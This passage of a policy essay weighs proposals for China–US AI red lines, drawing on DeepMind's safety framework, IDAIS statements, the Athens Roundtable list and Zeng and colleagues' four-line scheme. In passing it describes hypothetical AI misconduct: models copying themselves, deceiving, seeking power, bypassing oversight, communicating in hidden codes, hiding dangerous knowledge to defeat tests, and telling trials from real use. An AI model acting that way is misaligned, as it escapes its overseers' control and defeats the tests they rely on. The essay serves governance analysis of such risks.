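Google DeepMind's thresholds are a reasonable Western comparison. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without precautions. When a model reaches a relevant level, the company reviews a "safety case", a detailed argument that it has made the risk manageable, before any outside launch. It now also reviews one before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. In April 2026 the company added "Tracked Capability Levels" to catch less extreme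 risks sooner.

Despite its name, a Critical Capability Level is closer to Shanghai's yellow line than to its red one, because the company can proceed once it passes its own review. A negotiator who matched the most alarming terms in the two documents would wrongly pair it with the red line.

The company also assesses its own compliance. The Substack analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new tracked levels but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability. Self-assessment is tolerable in a voluntary policy, but a foreign government could hardly accept it as proof that a red line had not been crossed.

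### Who would have to be convinced

The IDAIS scientists tried to answer this at their dialogue in Venice in September 2024. In their statement, they proposed that developers demonstrate to their own country's authorities that their systems won't cross red lines such as the five from Beijing. They also proposed early-warning thresholds. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing. For a model above them, the developer would submit a safety case, by which they meant a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community.

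States would require independent audits before deployment, and the auditors would have access to the developer's staff, systems and records. States could also bar developers above the threshold from any further training or release until independent experts approve the safety case. Monitoring would continue afterwards.

IDAIS asks for more than tests because tests give only a rough estimate of how a model behaves. If a developer runs 100 trials and the model never tries to copy itself, the true rate of attempts could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need roughly three million clean trials, and even those would prove little if the model could distinguish a trial from real use. A convincing case would have to rely partly on the system's design, such as the lack of any route to the outside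 network.

Domestic authorities are a practical choice because neither Beijing nor Washington would let the other's inspectors into its best laboratories. The arrangement also suits China's existing approach. According to The Standard, China relies on developers' obligations, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing, and, unlike Anthropic, has not proposed placing independent monitors inside companies.

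An obvious objection is that a government may go easy on its own leading AI companies. A regulator in Beijing or Washington that found a dangerous ability in the country's best model would be under pressure to find an innocent explanation, especially if the rival country had just released a better model. American officials would also need new authority to require audits, since those in the White House accord are voluntary.

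IDAIS had partial answers. In Venice the scientists called for research into ways for states to check one another's claims, such as software records or mechanisms built into AI chips. In Beijing they had suggested denying countries access to global markets unless an international audit found their rules good enough. That threat would give the audit some force, but China and the United States would each suspect the other of using it as a trade barrier. Most of the verification methods don't exist yet. A first agreement might only need each authority to show the other how it tests models and which ones it has rejected.

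### One line or a list

Most people who campaign for red lines want several. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, urged governments to agree on "clear and verifiable" lines with robust enforcement by the end of 2026. It names dangers, from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment, but leaves governments to write the lines. That probably helped it collect prominent signatures, but it also left governments with no specific wording to accept or refuse. Some of the dangers also don't suit a red line. Nobody can forbid a model to cause unemployment, for example, because the unemployment would result from the decisions of thousands of separate employers. By late November 2026, China and the United States had published nothing closer to the campaign's goal than a dialogue and an incident channel.

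A closed session of the Athens Roundtable, a yearly conference on AI and the law, had gone into much more detail in London in December 2025. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* records how 76 experts from 16 countries discussed what AI should never do. It lists 18 possible red lines in seven areas, including bans on AI that launches nuclear weapons and on models that communicate in hidden codes. Hidden codes come up in three of the seven areas. The organisers say the lines had notable support but not full consensus.

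Several of these red lines would be hard to sign. One would outlaw "online learning", in which a system keeps updating itself while in use, and so could ban ordinary recommendation systems. Another would let AI recommend actions affecting critical infrastructure but never carry them out, although automatic systems have balanced power grids for decades. The line on weapons would block chemical structures and protein sequences that could be used to make a weapon, but many of those also have medical uses. China would not accept the ban on using AI to monitor people for their political beliefs.

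On weapons, though, the participants' conclusion was much the same as the four requirements. They saw an unusual chance for agreement because treaties already ban the weapons. Several wanted courts to apply those treaties to AI rather than have countries negotiate a new and possibly weaker one. Court rulings would take years and might not apply to a private company's chatbot, but the idea shows that lawyers can start from existing law. The Future Society also reports that many participants feared red lines would be purely symbolic without technical ways to verify them.

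Zeng and his co-authors have a different complaint about lists. They find the five Beijing lines "somewhat ad hoc", because no theory explains why those five and not others. Their own proposal starts from the way a disaster would unfold: something triggers a failure, the AI system fails, and the failure grows until it threatens everyone. Red lines should remove triggers, help people react quickly, or slow the spread. This leads them to four:

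1. AI must not bypass effective human oversight.
2. It must not help anyone carry out actions against masses of people without their consent.
3. It must not change the operating rules of infrastructure or environmental systems unless people authorise it.
4. It must not independently research technologies that don't benefit humanity.

Zeng and colleagues fit the five Beijing red lines into this scheme. They place deception and power seeking under oversight, cyberattacks under infrastructure, and replication and weapons under research.

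The scheme is better explained than the Beijing list, but its lines are harder to apply. The fourth restricts AI that researches weapons "independently", so a model that answered a terrorist's questions might not break it. The second allows exceptions where society has approved, and any government could claim that approval. A committee would struggle to agree on what counts as "technologies that don't benefit humanity". The paper acknowledges that each line needs refining. Its most useful point for a drafter is that the oversight line comes first because people can't enforce the others without it.

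That is a serious argument for a list. A ban on weapons assistance relies on tests, and a model that hides its knowledge of pathogens defeats them. A model that has copied itself elsewhere is beyond the reach of whoever set its safeguards. A short list also lets negotiators trade, so that China might accept limits on open models in return for something it wanted from Washington. And if governments ban only one thing, companies may take it as permission for everything else. (IDAIS called its list "non-exhaustive", partly avoiding that.)

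The main argument against a list is that it would be harder to get signed than a single red line. Suppose each line has an 80 per cent chance of acceptance by both governments. If the chances were independent, a package of five would have a 33 per cent chance of being accepted in full, and a package of 18 less than 2 per cent. The odds are better in real negotiations, because governments that accept one line are more likely to accept the next, and diplomats can drop any line they can't agree on. But each extra line gives somebody a reason to object, and the vaguest line tends to make the rest vaguer. The Athens list would bring political surveillance and children's use of chatbots into talks in which the two sides have yet to define an incident.

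On this evidence, the better opening proposal is the weapons clause alone, with a duty on developers not to mislead the authority that checks compliance. That duty would address part of the deception problem without requiring proof of what a model intended. Self-replication is the natural subject for a second red line. Both governments would give up less by accepting it than by accepting the weapons clause, but the Chinese wording on it is weaker and nobody has settled what counts as a copy. The technical group that Xiao proposed could work on that definition during negotiations on the weapons clause.
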